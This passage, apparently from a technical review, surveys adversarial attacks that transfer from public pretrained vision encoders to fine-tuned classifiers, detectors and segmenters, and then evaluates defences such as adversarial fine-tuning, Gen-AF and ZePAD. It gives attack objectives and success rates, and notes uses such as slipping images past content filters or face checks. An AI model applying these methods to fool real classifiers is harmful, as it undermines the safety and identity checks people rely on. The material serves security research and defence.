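| ViT-Small | 16.78% | 74.41% | 93.07% |
| ViT-Base, as printed in the size comparison | 20.66% | 91.15% | 88.25% |
| ViT-Base, AugReg figures from the main experiment | 35.28% | 91.15% | 95.15% |
| ViT-Large | 4.75% | 58.23% | 75.25% |

In the printed figures, the error rate DTA causes falls steadily as the network grows. With the figures from the main experiment, ViT-Base is slightly easier to attack than ViT-Small, so the trend is no longer steady. The copying error therefore undermines the claim of a gradual trend, but ViT-Large is the hardest to fool under every attack with either set of figures.

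DTA's average against ViT-Large fell because it reached only 72% on CIFAR10 and 41% on SVHN, the two datasets on which the DINO models were also most robust. It still reached 92% on CIFAR100 and 96% on Food. PAP had practically no effect against ViT-Large on CIFAR10, where the model's error rate was 0.90%.

The comparison also covers only one pretraining method, AugReg, so developers who fine-tune a large DINOv2 or MAE model can't use these results to estimate their own risk.

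### Detection and segmentation

Zheng and colleagues also attacked an object detector and a segmentation model, both fine-tuned from the MAE ViT-base encoder. They scored detection by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the detector finds objects and draws boxes around them, and segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU). Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Detection on COCO (mAP) | Segmentation on ADE20k (mIoU) |
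|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 48.13 |
| NRDM | 45.8 | 23.95 |
| PAP | 35.7 | 17.45 |
| DTA | 35.6 | 15.54 |

The detector kept more than two thirds of its score, while the segmentation model kept only about a third. Part of the difference may come from how the detector was attacked. Zheng and colleagues used a 448 by 448 region in the upper left corner of the image, because detectors pad pictures of different shapes to a common size. If the rest of the picture stayed clean, objects there would have been easy to find.

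DTA barely beat PAP on either task, as one would expect with an MAE encoder. These results don't show whether per-image attacks would also beat universal ones on detectors built on DINO, where PAP was weak.

Ban and Dong had already tested PAP on the same kinds of task, but their segmentation result is very different from that of Zheng and colleagues. Both teams attacked a ViT-base model pretrained with MAE and fine-tuned on ADE20k. Zheng and colleagues report a score of 17.45 under PAP with a budget of 10/255. Ban and Dong report 39.44 with a larger budget of 0.05, and the other attacks in their test left scores between 39.38 and 42.67. The teams may have fitted the pattern to larger images differently, which can matter a great deal for a pattern computed at 224 by 224 pixels. Without a rerun of the test, it is unclear whether PAP's effect on segmentation is modest or severe.

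Ban and Dong tested detection with a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo v2 and fine-tuned on COCO. PAP lowered the score to 26.5, compared with 29.8 for the best older attack and 34.2 for the weakest. Ban and Dong don't list the clean score, but it is unlikely to be lower than 34.2, so PAP probably lowered the score by at least 7.7 points.

### AdvEncoder after full fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues tested full fine-tuning as a possible defence against AdvEncoder, their universal attack on frozen encoders. They took encoders pretrained with MoCo v2+ and fine-tuned all the weights on ten classes from each of CIFAR10, STL10, GTSRB and ImageNet before applying the attack. They concluded that it "still has excellent attack performance", but they present the results only in charts, without printed success rates.

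The test is also easy for the attacker. Zhou and colleagues describe the defence as fine-tuning the whole model on a small amount of data, so the weights probably stay closer to their public values. The test covers only one pretraining method and small classifiers. PAP behaved very differently on MAE and DINO, so success against one fine-tuned encoder is weak evidence that the attack would work on the other thirteen, which Zhou and colleagues attacked frozen, once they are fine-tuned. It is even weaker evidence for large vision transformers.

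### Tests by other groups

Independent experiments since 2025 agree that attacks survive parameter-efficient fine-tuning. They are much less clear about full fine-tuning.

Pulfer and colleagues trained three large vision encoders for ImageNet classification, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. The LoRA version added rank-8 matrices to the queries and values in the attention layers. The researchers then computed perturbations on the original public models, with and without knowledge of the task. LoRA did not stop either kind of attack, but full fine-tuning "greatly reduced" the effectiveness of both.

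That contradicts the 93.1% that Zheng and colleagues report for DTA, but the two tests differ in several ways that favour DTA. Zheng and colleagues use a budget of 10/255, about four times the typical change in Pulfer and colleagues' attacked images. DTA also searches for vulnerable layers in the middle of the network, whereas Pulfer and colleagues' standard attack targets the output of the last layer, which fine-tuning changes most.

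The downstream data differ too. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, many times more than any of Zheng and colleagues' datasets, so fine-tuning on it may have moved the weights farther. The safest reading is that full fine-tuning weakens faint perturbations aimed at the final features, but that an attacker with a larger perturbation budget and a better choice of layer can often overcome this. Running both attacks on the same fine-tuned models at the same budget would show how much of the difference comes from the attack and how much from the victim model.

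In the broadest study, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of public encoders, using four fine-tuning techniques and four datasets. They compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. In their "backbone attack", the attacker has only the public encoder and runs PGD to lower the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings. Other attackers also know something about the victim, such as its dataset or fine-tuning method. They train a proxy model, their own copy of the victim, from the same encoder and compute ordinary adversarial perturbations on it. The study made about 20,000 comparisons between proxies and victims.

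Arakelyan and colleagues found that the backbone attack was generally more effective than attacks using proxies built with limited knowledge. It also beat a strong attack that sends many queries to the victim, and was nearly as effective as one with full access to the victim's weights. They conclude that the public encoder's weights help an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the developer built the model.

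This is good evidence that a simple attack works across many encoders, but it applies less directly to current models. The encoders are mainly ResNets and AlexNets (an early convolutional network), trained with methods such as colourizing grey photographs or solving image jigsaws, plus two small transformers trained with DINO. The headline finding also covers all four fine-tuning techniques together, so it doesn't show how well the backbone attack works against full fine-tuning alone. The success rate, like DTA's, includes mistakes the victim would make without the attack.

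*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studies attacks on detectors of manipulated faces and other synthetic media. The attacker computes perturbations on one finished detector and tries them on others. The perturbations transferred much better between detectors that had been fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, especially when the attack optimized each perturbation over many random transformations of the image. Fine-tuning evidently did not erase the weaknesses that the detectors had inherited.

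The attacker in this study knows the task and has a trained detector for it, so it has more information than a downstream-agnostic attacker. The results therefore support the idea that weaknesses survive fine-tuning, but they don't measure how well an attacker could exploit them using only the public encoder. The paper also cautions that a low success rate may mean only that the attacker chose an unsuitable source model. It leaves open whether the pattern would hold if the same detectors were retrained from different random starting points.

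## Making an unknown classifier give a chosen answer

Making a classifier give one particular label is harder than making it give any wrong label. With ten classes, an untargeted attacker can succeed with any of nine wrong labels, while a targeted attacker needs one specific label. Targeted attacks also usually work by raising the chosen label's score, which requires the classifier's head. An attacker who has only the public encoder can't compute that score and doesn't know which labels exist.

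Attackers get around the second problem by choosing an example picture instead of a label. A head on a frozen encoder gives the same output for two pictures with the same embedding, so an attacker who wants the answer "dog" can imitate the embedding of a dog picture from any source.

### Imitating a threat image

Lei and colleagues call the example a threat image and their method the Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack (TDAA). The attacker trains a generator as follows.

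1. Compute the threat image's embedding with the public encoder.
2. Give the generator a clean image from the attacker's dataset. It outputs a pattern made for that image.
3. Cut the pattern back to the limit ε and add it to the image.
4. Compute the embedding of the result with the same encoder, whose weights stay fixed.
5. Compute the loss and adjust the generator's weights to lower it.

The loss has two parts:

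L = 2 · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x′)‖ + ‖δ‖

Here g is the encoder, x the clean image, δ the pattern and x′ the threat image. The first part is the distance between the two embeddings, and the second is the length of the pattern. Lengthening the pattern by one unit lowers the loss only if it brings the embeddings more than half a unit closer.

The size of the pattern therefore depends on the encoder. If one encoder's embeddings lie twice as far apart as another's, the same relative progress towards the threat image is rewarded twice as much, so the generator can use a larger pattern. Success rates on two encoders may then come from perturbations of different sizes, unless the limit ε prevents this. Lei and colleagues don't give its value.

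In Lei and colleagues' test on an encoder trained with SupCon, raising the weight from 2 to 5 increased the success rate on ANIMALS10 from 98.25% to 100% but made the changes to the images noticeable.

A trained generator works on any new image, but only for one threat image, whose embedding is part of the loss.

#### Why one pattern is not enough

A universal pattern has to move images with many different embeddings to the same place in embedding space. Lei and colleagues tested how well one pattern can do this by optimizing a fixed pattern in place of their generator, with the rest of the method unchanged. On average over seven encoders, the fixed pattern made classifiers give the threat image's label to 35% of CIFAR10 images, 76% of STL10 images and 9% of ANIMALS10 images. The generator reached more than 99.9% on all three datasets.

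Lei and colleagues also replaced the distance between embeddings with other measures. With InfoNCE, the contrastive loss that AdvEncoder uses, the success rate was 9.5% to 12%, about how often an accurate ten-class classifier would give the chosen answer with no attack. They explain that InfoNCE needs contrasting examples, while here every image has the same target.

Cosine similarity gave erratic results. On an encoder trained with NNCLR, it succeeded on 100% of CIFAR10 images and 0% of STL10 images. Lei and colleagues point out that cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length, which can change a head's answer. For example, a head might score "dog" as 0.5 times the length and "cat" as 0.2 times the length plus 1. At length 10 it answers "dog" (5 against 3), but at length 2 it answers "cat" (1 against 1.4). Distance was not always better, though. On STL10 with a MoCo v3 encoder, cosine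 similarity reached 100% and distance only 73%.

### Targeted fooling rates

The main tests use ten ResNet-18 encoders, each pretrained on CIFAR10 with a different method and then frozen. The table shows the average targeted fooling rate over the ten encoders, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

| Attacker's dataset | CIFAR10 classifiers | STL10 classifiers | ANIMALS10 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
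| CIFAR10 | 100% (99.98–100) | 93.4% (73–100) | 60.8% (21–98) |
| STL10 | 99.3% (93–100) | 94.8% (56–100) | 88.6% (51–99.9) |
| ANIMALS10 | 99.4% (96–100) | 95.4% (77–100) | 97.7% (86–100) |

The CIFAR10 column is the easiest test because the victim's images come from the encoder's own pretraining data. An attacker with tiny pictures gets 60.8% against a victim that classifies larger photographs of animals. The 88.6% with STL10 suggests that this attacker could easily do better by collecting ordinary photographs. Part of that gain may come from STL10's similarity to the victim's data, since it also contains several kinds of animal.

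A targeted attack can fail by giving an image some other wrong label or by leaving it in its original class. With CIFAR10 as the attacker's dataset and ANIMALS10 as the victim's, the attack produced the target label for 27% of images on a MoCo v2+ encoder and 21% on a MoCo v3 encoder. The MoCo v2+ classifier got only 14% of the images right, so about 60% received some other wrong label, which would count as a success for an untargeted attack. The MoCo v3 classifier got 55% right, so many of those images probably stayed in their original class.

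TDAA also steered image retrieval toward a target class. With CIFAR10 as the attacker's dataset, the average "top-10" targeted fooling rate was 99.9% on CIFAR10, 97.0% on STL10 and 79.6% on ANIMALS10. Lei and colleagues don't define this rate. If an attack counts as a success when just one of the ten results shows the target class, a high rate is easier to reach than it is with classifiers.

#### The comparison with other attacks

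Lei and colleagues compare TDAA with AdvEncoder, PAP and three older universal attacks, using six encoders, with CIFAR10 as the attacker's dataset and STL10 as the victim's. They report that TDAA did better on every encoder, with an average targeted fooling rate of 89%. The other attacks have no target, so a targeted fooling rate would mean little for them. The results appear only in a chart that includes accuracy without an attack, so it probably plots accuracy. TDAA left the six classifiers with an average accuracy of 18%.

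This comparison favours TDAA because it computes a separate pattern for each image, under an unstated limit, while the other attacks apply one pattern to all images. A more informative comparison would be with PGD that moves each image's embedding towards the threat image's under a fixed limit. Without that test, it isn't clear what the generator adds besides speed.

### Whether it was the first targeted attack

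Lei and colleagues describe TDAA as, to their knowledge, the first targeted adversarial attack on pretrained encoders. This may be true among the attacks that followed PAP and AdvEncoder, since *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* still assumed an untargeted attacker in February 2026. But researchers had for a decade been perturbing inputs to imitate a chosen input's features.

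Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, minimized the distance between a perturbed image's internal features and those of a "guide" image, while limiting the perturbation to 10/255. In one test, they matched features in a late layer of CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, for 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures. The network gave the perturbed image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never its original label. Other networks gave it the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. The method used no labels, but the tests used each network's original classifier, not a downstream model. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) used a similar loss and also allowed any list of feature values as the target, even one that no real image produces.

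#### A target picture from the victim's task

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, applied the idea to classifiers that developers had built on public networks. They assume the attacker knows which public network the developer used, its weights, and which layers the developer froze. The attacker doesn't know the classifier's weights or training data, and may send the classifier only a few queries, perhaps one. Wang and colleagues later relax the assumptions about the network and the frozen layers.

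The attack changes a source image so that its features at the last frozen layer match those of a target image. It limits the change with DSSIM, which measures the structural difference between two images and is 0 when they are identical, so the budgets don't convert to a per-pixel limit like 10/255. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 random pairs of source and target images from each task.

| Victim's task | Layers the developer trained | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
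|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | The last one | 92.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 irises | The last one | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | The last 6 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 flowers | All | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The untargeted attack tried five target images for each source image and kept the closest match. On traffic signs, getting one chosen answer was much harder than getting any wrong answer, even from the same victim classifier.

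The target images in these tests came from the victim classifier's own classes. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, object that an attacker who wants to get past a face or voice check usually has no such image or recording, and that one who did could just present it. This objection is strong for an automatic check but weaker where a person also looks at the picture, because a perturbed photograph still shows the original face.

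#### No target picture at all

Rezaei and Liu's attacker has only the public network, with no target images, class names or scores from the victim. The attack makes one number in the embedding very large and keeps the others at or below zero, where the network's next step turns negative values into zero. For number i, it searches for an image x that minimizes

(g(x)ᵢ − 1000)² + 0.01 · Σ max(0, g(x)ₗ)²

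where the sum runs over all the other numbers. Suppose a linear head multiplies number i by 0.3 for one person and 0.1 for another. At a value of 1,000 the scores are 300 and 100, so the classifier is almost certain that it sees the first person.

The attacker can't tell in advance which person a crafted image will be identified as, so the attack works through the numbers in the encoder's embedding one at a time. Rezaei and Liu tested it on face classifiers built on VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network whose embedding has 4,096 numbers. When the classifier had five people to choose from, 88% of the crafted images were identified as one of them with at least 99% confidence, and it took 48 images on average to produce all five names. With 20 people, 79% of the images reached that confidence, and it took 413 on average to produce all 20 names.

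An attacker who needs to pass as anyone on a list could therefore often succeed on the first attempt, but one who needs to pass as a particular person must try many images and see the classifier's answers. The loss also doesn't limit how much the image changes. The value of 1,000 is about 20 times the largest value Rezaei and Liu saw for ordinary faces, and the attack almost never worked with a value of 50.

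#### A sentence as the target

The clearest precedent for TDAA is a targeted attack by Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, where the attacker doesn't know the downstream task. It attacks encoders that embed images, text and sound in one space, so the target can be a sentence or a sound. The attack uses PGD to raise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the perturbed image and the target.

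On 100 ImageNet pictures with randomly assigned target labels, perturbations with a budget of only 1/255 produced the target label in 93% of cases on the ImageBind encoder and 90% on AudioCLIP. With budgets of 4/255 or more, they succeeded every time. The attacked models were zero-shot classifiers and the targets were labels from the same dataset, so the attacker didn't have to guess an unknown list of classes.

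Generators for targeted attacks aren't new either. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trained them on unsupervised features, without information about class boundaries. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used a frozen CLIP encoder to train a network that takes the embedding of any target image and outputs a pattern to add to an unrelated picture. Unlike TDAA's generator, this network can handle a new target without retraining. Its training loss is a form of InfoNCE, which works because every image in a batch has a different target, so the others can serve as negatives.

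Two other early attacks on public encoders are less similar to TDAA. The attack in *Headless Horseman* (2020) needs neither the head nor the labels, but the paper reports lost accuracy, not chosen answers. *BadEncoder* (2021) does obtain chosen answers by planting a hidden trigger in the encoder before developers download it, so the attacker must be able to distribute a tampered encoder.

| Attack | What stands in for the label | What the attacker needs besides the encoder | Limit on the change |
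|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A picture of the target class | The number of frozen layers | DSSIM of 0.003 to 0.01 |
| Rezaei and Liu | Nothing | The victim's answers, to see which attempts work | None |
| Zhang, Jha and colleagues | A sentence or a sound | Nothing | 1/255 to 32/255 |
| Lei and colleagues | Any picture | A set of unrelated images | Not stated |

TDAA's new contribution is therefore narrower than claimed. It applies the example-picture idea to encoders from ten training methods, using a generator that adapts the pattern to each image, and measures how well this works across downstream datasets.

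### Fine-tuned and larger encoders

Lei and colleagues also attacked six encoders after fine-tuning each one, together with a head, on STL10. The targeted fooling rate averaged 97%, and only the encoder trained with ReSSL averaged below 99%. With CIFAR10 as the attacker's dataset, the rate for that encoder was 71%, compared with 99% when it was frozen.

The choice of encoders may inflate this result. Lei and colleagues left out four encoders, including the three on which TDAA was weakest in the STL10 tests with frozen encoders, at 73%, 74% and 88%. They attribute the attack's success to the encoder's weights changing very little during training, but they report neither the learning rate nor how much the weights changed. Fine-tuning is also the only countermeasure they test, although one of their stated aims is for the attack to survive common defences.

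Wang and colleagues' results also depend on how much the encoder changed. Their 1.1% targeted success on flowers was against a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50. When they followed a PyTorch tutorial to fine-tune a smaller network, targeted success was 87.4%, almost the same as the 88.0% with a frozen encoder. They suggest that 25 passes through the data at a low learning rate barely changed the weights. That classifier also had only two classes, ants and bees, so any wrong answer was the target.

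Zhang, Jha and colleagues saw a similar dependence in AudioCLIP, whose makers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on sound and video. Perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 CLIP encoder worked on a partly trained version of AudioCLIP in 88% of cases, but did not transfer to the final version.

Fine-tuning probably protects better against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones. PAP can attack the first layer, which fine-tuning changes least, because it only has to disrupt the features there. A targeted attack has to reproduce another picture's features, and a faint pattern can't replace the lines and edges that early layers record. Targeted attacks therefore work better at later layers, which fine-tuning changes most. On the face classifier, Wang and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded 92.6% of the time when it matched features at layer 15, but only 1.2% of the time when it matched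 them at layer 10 or earlier.

The evidence is better for larger frozen encoders. When Lei and colleagues ran TDAA on CLIP's ViT-B/32, the targeted fooling rate was at least 97% in eight of nine combinations of datasets. The exception was 68%, again with CIFAR10 as the attacker's dataset and ANIMALS10 as the victim's. (The table's heading suggests the reverse, but the accuracies under attack fit only this reading.) Lei and colleagues don't say whether the classifiers used sentences or a trained layer. Zhang, Jha and colleagues' results on ImageBind, whose image encoder is much larger than ViT-B/32, are stronger evidence that size alone doesn't prevent a targeted attack. None of these papers tests a targeted attack on a large vision transformer after full fine-tuning.

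### Which label the example stands for

Even a perfect match with the example gives the attacker only the label that the victim classifier assigns to that example. The targeted fooling rate doesn't measure whether the attacker wanted that label.

Lei and colleagues tested nine other threat images, all from ANIMALS10. Six of them showed an elephant, a butterfly, a cow, a sheep, a spider and a squirrel, none of which has a class in CIFAR10 or STL10. The sheep picture had a rate of 100% on both datasets, so the classifiers gave every attacked image the same answer as the sheep picture, but that answer can't have been "sheep". An attacker without access to the classifier could not have known whether it would be "dog", "deer" or something else.

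How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past a content filter can imitate a plainly harmless one without knowing the filter's labels. One who wants a particular product code or person's name needs a picture that the victim already recognizes as that product or person. Classifiers for different tasks may also give the same embedding different labels, such as "dog" and "coast" for a picture of a dog on a beach.

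A target sentence specifies the wanted concept more precisely than a target picture, but it may work against fewer classifiers. Zhang, Jha and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.29 between real images and their own labels in ImageBind, while their perturbed images reached 0.96 with the target text at 16/255. Because the perturbed embeddings are so much closer to text than those of real pictures, a linear probe trained only on pictures might classify them unpredictably. One test suggests that this isn't always a serious problem. When an image generator received the perturbed embeddings, a separate classifier gave the target label to 64% of the resulting pictures, although the same generator reproduced the right label for only 42% of clean images.

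An attacker who can send the victim one query can check an example more simply by submitting it unmodified and reading the label. If the label is not the one the attacker wants, testing another example takes one more query. With TDAA, the attacker can wait to train the generator until a suitable example turns up.

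## What defence experiments show about the strength of the attacks

Almost none of the classifiers described so far had a defence. A developer who expects an attack can process incoming images, alter the encoder or train it on attacked images. Experiments with these defences show how much an attack's success depends on the classifier being undefended. They tend to overstate how well the defences work, though, because in nearly all of them the attacker computes perturbations on the original public encoder without accounting for the defence.

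### Defences that don't harden the encoder

Zhou and colleagues adapted four defences to pretrained encoders and concluded that the results further prove AdvEncoder's strength. A later paper from the same group, *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, gives fuller results for AdvEncoder and PAP. The attacked models were traffic-sign classifiers built on ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on ImageNet, and the attacker computed the perturbations on CIFAR10 images. The success rate is the share of predictions changed.

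| Defence | What the developer does | Success rate that remained | Cost in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing | Applies one of 19 kinds of noise, blur, compression or other distortion | At the strongest setting, above 40% for AdvEncoder; above 55% for PAP, except with Gaussian blur | Over 50% for fog and snow, even at the weakest setting |
| Pruning | Deletes the least important weights | Only marginally lower with 60% of the weights gone | Nearly 30% with 60% of the weights gone |
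| Distillation | Trains a new encoder to imitate the public one | Above 50% on average | Noticeable |
| Adversarial training of the head | Trains only the linear layer on attacked images | Above 50% on average | Noticeable |

The image-processing results are weaker evidence of the attacks' strength than they seem. Heavy snow changes many labels without any attack, so a success rate of 40% at the strongest setting may partly measure the effect of the snow. It is unclear whether the clean images in the comparison were distorted in the same way. Snow is also an unrealistic defence. Mild blur or JPEG compression is more realistic, but the figures for the strongest settings don't show how well it works.

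The failure of training only the head is more informative, and it is expected in theory because the head still receives the shifted embedding that the attacker computed. AdvEncoder also groups attacked images into one cluster, so a linear layer has little information with which to separate them. Zhu and colleagues' small two-layer head was similarly limited.

### Starting from an encoder that is already robust

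Adversarial training of a whole network, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

For each training image x with label y, the inner step searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the loss L. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image. If the encoder's provider does this during pretraining, every developer who downloads the encoder starts from weights already trained against such perturbations.

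Zheng and colleagues ran the attacks on classifiers built on XCiT, a vision transformer that other researchers had adversarially pretrained on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255. The error rate under every attack was below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA. DTA, the strongest attack, averaged 93% and 95% against models built on ordinary encoders. Zheng and colleagues left AdaptFormer out of the analysis because it performed poorly on XCiT.

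This was a hard test for the defence, because the attacker had the hardened public weights and used a larger perturbation budget (10/255) than pretraining did. The error rates also include the models' ordinary mistakes. The ordinary encoders were ViT-base models with a different architecture, so the comparison with them is not fully controlled, but it is hard to attribute such a large fall to architecture alone.

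LoRA models built on a robust encoder had error rates under attack almost 10 points higher than fully fine-tuned ones, at similar clean accuracy. The same pattern appeared with ordinary encoders.

### Adversarial fine-tuning against one attack or the other

Most public encoders were not adversarially pretrained, so a developer has to harden them during fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR10 classifiers on images attacked with either PAP or DTA at a budget of 4/255, and tested them at 10/255. The table's rows for undefended models come from the error rates in their main experiment.

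| Encoder | Trained against | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PAP | Accuracy under DTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | Nothing | – | 80.3% | 8.1% |
| AugReg | PAP | 97.7% | 97.9% | 26.3% |
| AugReg | DTA | 90.5% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| MAE | Nothing | – | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| MAE | PAP | 96.5% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| MAE | DTA | 96.4% | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| DINO | Nothing | – | 91.6% | 25.2% |
| DINO | PAP | 98.3% | 98.4% | 24.4% |
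| DINO | DTA | 89.1% | 89.7% | 88.1% |

Training against PAP gave the DINO model no added protection against DTA, helped the AugReg model a little, and protected the MAE model completely. This is probably because both attacks target the first layer of an MAE encoder, so a model that resists one also resists the other. On DINO and AugReg, DTA targets later layers, and PAP training does not teach the model to resist attacks there.

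Training against DTA protected all three models from both attacks. For AugReg and DINO, accuracy on ordinary images was 7 to 9 points lower than with PAP training, which means four to six times as many mistakes.

The 88% accuracy that Zheng and colleagues report at 10/255, after training at only 4/255, is far higher than adversarially trained CIFAR10 classifiers usually reach when the attacker has their weights. Zhu and colleagues, for example, got 31.5% at 8/255 after training the encoder and head for robustness. The architectures differ a lot, but the gap suggests that the defended models learned to resist perturbations made on the public encoder rather than perturbations in general. Zheng and colleagues tested each model only on CIFAR10 and only against the two attacks used in training.

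### Gen-AF

*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* introduced Gen-AF in 2024, a method meant to harden a downstream model without losing what the encoder learned in pretraining. To use it, the developer needs only the public encoder and the labelled downstream images.

1. Run PGD on every training image, using the starting model, and store the attacked copies.
2. Train the encoder and head together on the attacked copies with the correct labels. The encoder's learning rate is 0.0001 and the head's is 0.005, fifty times larger.
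3. For each layer, find out how much the loss on attacked images can rise when only that layer's weights change by a small amount.
4. Freeze the 80% of layers that matter most by this measure, and train the remaining 20% on clean images.

The loss in the second step has two terms:

L = L_attacked + 20 · L_neighbours

L_attacked is the ordinary classification loss on the attacked images. L_neighbours uses the same neighbour weights as the topology term in AdvCLIP, but for the opposite purpose: the AdvCLIP attacker wants to scramble the pattern of neighbours and the Gen-AF developer wants to keep it. If w is the weight between two clean images and v the weight between their attacked versions, then

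L_neighbours = Σ [ w · log(w/v) + (1 − w) · log((1 − w)/(1 − v)) ]

The sum is zero when the attack changes none of the weights. In the earlier example, an image had two neighbours with weights 0.625 and 0.375. If an attack swapped the two weights, the sum would be 0.26.

As printed, this formula compares clean and attacked images inside the model being trained, so it doesn't tie either to the original encoder. The small learning rate probably does more to preserve the pretrained features. In a test on STL10 with a SimCLR encoder, clean accuracy after the first training stage was 77.8% with an encoder learning rate of 0.0001, 56.1% with 0.001 and 24.5% with 0.01. Training the least sensitive layers on clean images then raised clean accuracy to 82.1% and robust accuracy from 75.9% to 77.5%.

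#### Gains and losses

The main tests cover ten ResNet-18 encoders, pretrained on either CIFAR10 or ImageNet, and six downstream datasets. Each table cell shows three accuracies averaged over the ten encoders: clean accuracy after standard training, clean accuracy after Gen-AF, and accuracy after Gen-AF under AdvEncoder's universal perturbation.

| Downstream dataset | CIFAR10 encoders | ImageNet encoders |
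|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 93%, 85%, 74% | 72%, 74%, 63% |
| GTSRB | 95%, 100%, 94% | 89%, 100%, 95% |
| SVHN | 93%, 86%, 77% | 71%, 77%, 60% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 57%, 81%, 73% | 72%, 79%, 71% |
| STL10 | 82%, 79%, 67% | 64%, 67%, 57% |
| ANIMALS10 | 80%, 91%, 86% | 63%, 89%, 78% |

Classifiers defended with Gen-AF kept between 57% and 95% accuracy under attack. Undefended classifiers kept 13% to 54% in a separate rerun of AdvEncoder on frozen encoders. The gain is large, though the two experiments used different heads. Gen-AF reduced average clean accuracy by 4 to 8 points in three of the twelve settings, all with CIFAR10 encoders. Some individual encoders lost much more than the average. On STL10, the BYOL encoder's clean accuracy fell from 83% to 61%.

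The increases in clean accuracy are harder to attribute to the defence. The accuracy of ANIMALS10 classifiers built on ImageNet encoders rose from 63% to 89%, which suggests that the standard models were poorly trained. A fair control would train on clean images only, with the same schedule and learning rates as the defended models. If that control scored above 89%, the defence would have lowered clean accuracy, and the table doesn't show this.

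Gen-AF also failed in a few settings. With CIFAR10 encoders and the 20-class ImageNet task, PAP reduced the accuracy of the classifier built on NNCLR from 84% to 14%. AdvEncoder reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR10 classifier built on DINO from 89% to 35%.

One experiment compared Gen-AF with older kinds of adversarial training, using STL10 and ImageNet encoders. TRADES, which penalises a model when its outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image differ, gave the SimCLR model 50.8% accuracy on clean images and 50.4% to 51.0% under five universal attacks. The attacks barely affected this model, but standard training would have given it 62.8% on clean images. Gen-AF reached 68.7% on clean images and 62.3% to 68.7% under attack. Ordinary adversarial training with PGD reached only 22.2% on clean images, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Its training probably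 failed, perhaps because its settings didn't suit a pretrained encoder.

To defend against patches, the developer also has to distort the images before passing them to a Gen-AF model. With this step, the model correctly classified more than 90% of traffic signs carrying AdvEncoder's patch, with little loss of clean accuracy. Distorting the images for an undefended model weakened the patch but also reduced accuracy a lot.

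### ZePAD

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) introduced ZePAD, which combines three encoders. It is meant to harden the encoders only once for many downstream tasks, without losing any accuracy on clean images.

1. Take the public encoder and a second public encoder trained with a different self-supervised method, usually BYOL.
2. Fine-tune both on attacked images, with a loss of the same form as Gen-AF's.
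3. Train a third encoder from scratch on the developer's own clean images, using SimCLR.
4. Freeze all three encoders and train a separate three-layer head on each.
5. Combine the three answers, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

If m is the highest probability that one head assigns to any class, its confidence is

c = m · exp(3(m − 0.5))

and its weight is c divided by the sum of the three confidences. Suppose the first hardened encoder's head gives a picture 90% for "cat", the second gives 60% for "dog" and the clean one gives 85% for "dog". A plain average puts "cat" at 48%, so the answer would be "dog". The confidences are 2.99, 0.81 and 2.43, which raise "cat" to 54%.

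The rule relies on a fooled head having low confidence in its wrong answer. If the perturbation made the clean encoder's head 99% confident in "dog", "cat" would drop to 38%. Attacks can produce such high confidence, as most of Rezaei and Liu's crafted faces were given a name with at least 99% confidence.

ZePAD justifies the rule by arguing that a network trained only on clean images is more confident on clean images than one trained on a mixture. The proof gives attacked images the same share of influence at every image, but that share should depend on how likely an attack is to produce the particular image. For a typical clean photograph it could be close to zero, and the difference in confidence would then disappear. The main text also describes the clean encoder as consistently more confident on clean images, but an appendix describes the three confidences on those images as almost the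 same. On CIFAR10, the weighting raised robust accuracy only from 75.8% with a plain average to 77.7%, and left clean accuracy about equal.

Most of the protection comes from using several encoders and hardening two of them. The ablation below uses a DINO encoder pretrained and hardened on CIFAR10 and tested on ANIMALS10.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AdvEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.0% | 35.5% |
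| Three encoders, none hardened | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| Two hardened encoders, no clean encoder | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| Full ZePAD | 91.7% | 74.7% |

Adding two other encoders alongside DINO raised robust accuracy by 24 points without any hardening. The attacker had computed the perturbation on DINO alone, so two of the three answers came from encoders it was not designed to fool.

#### What "zero-sacrifice" means

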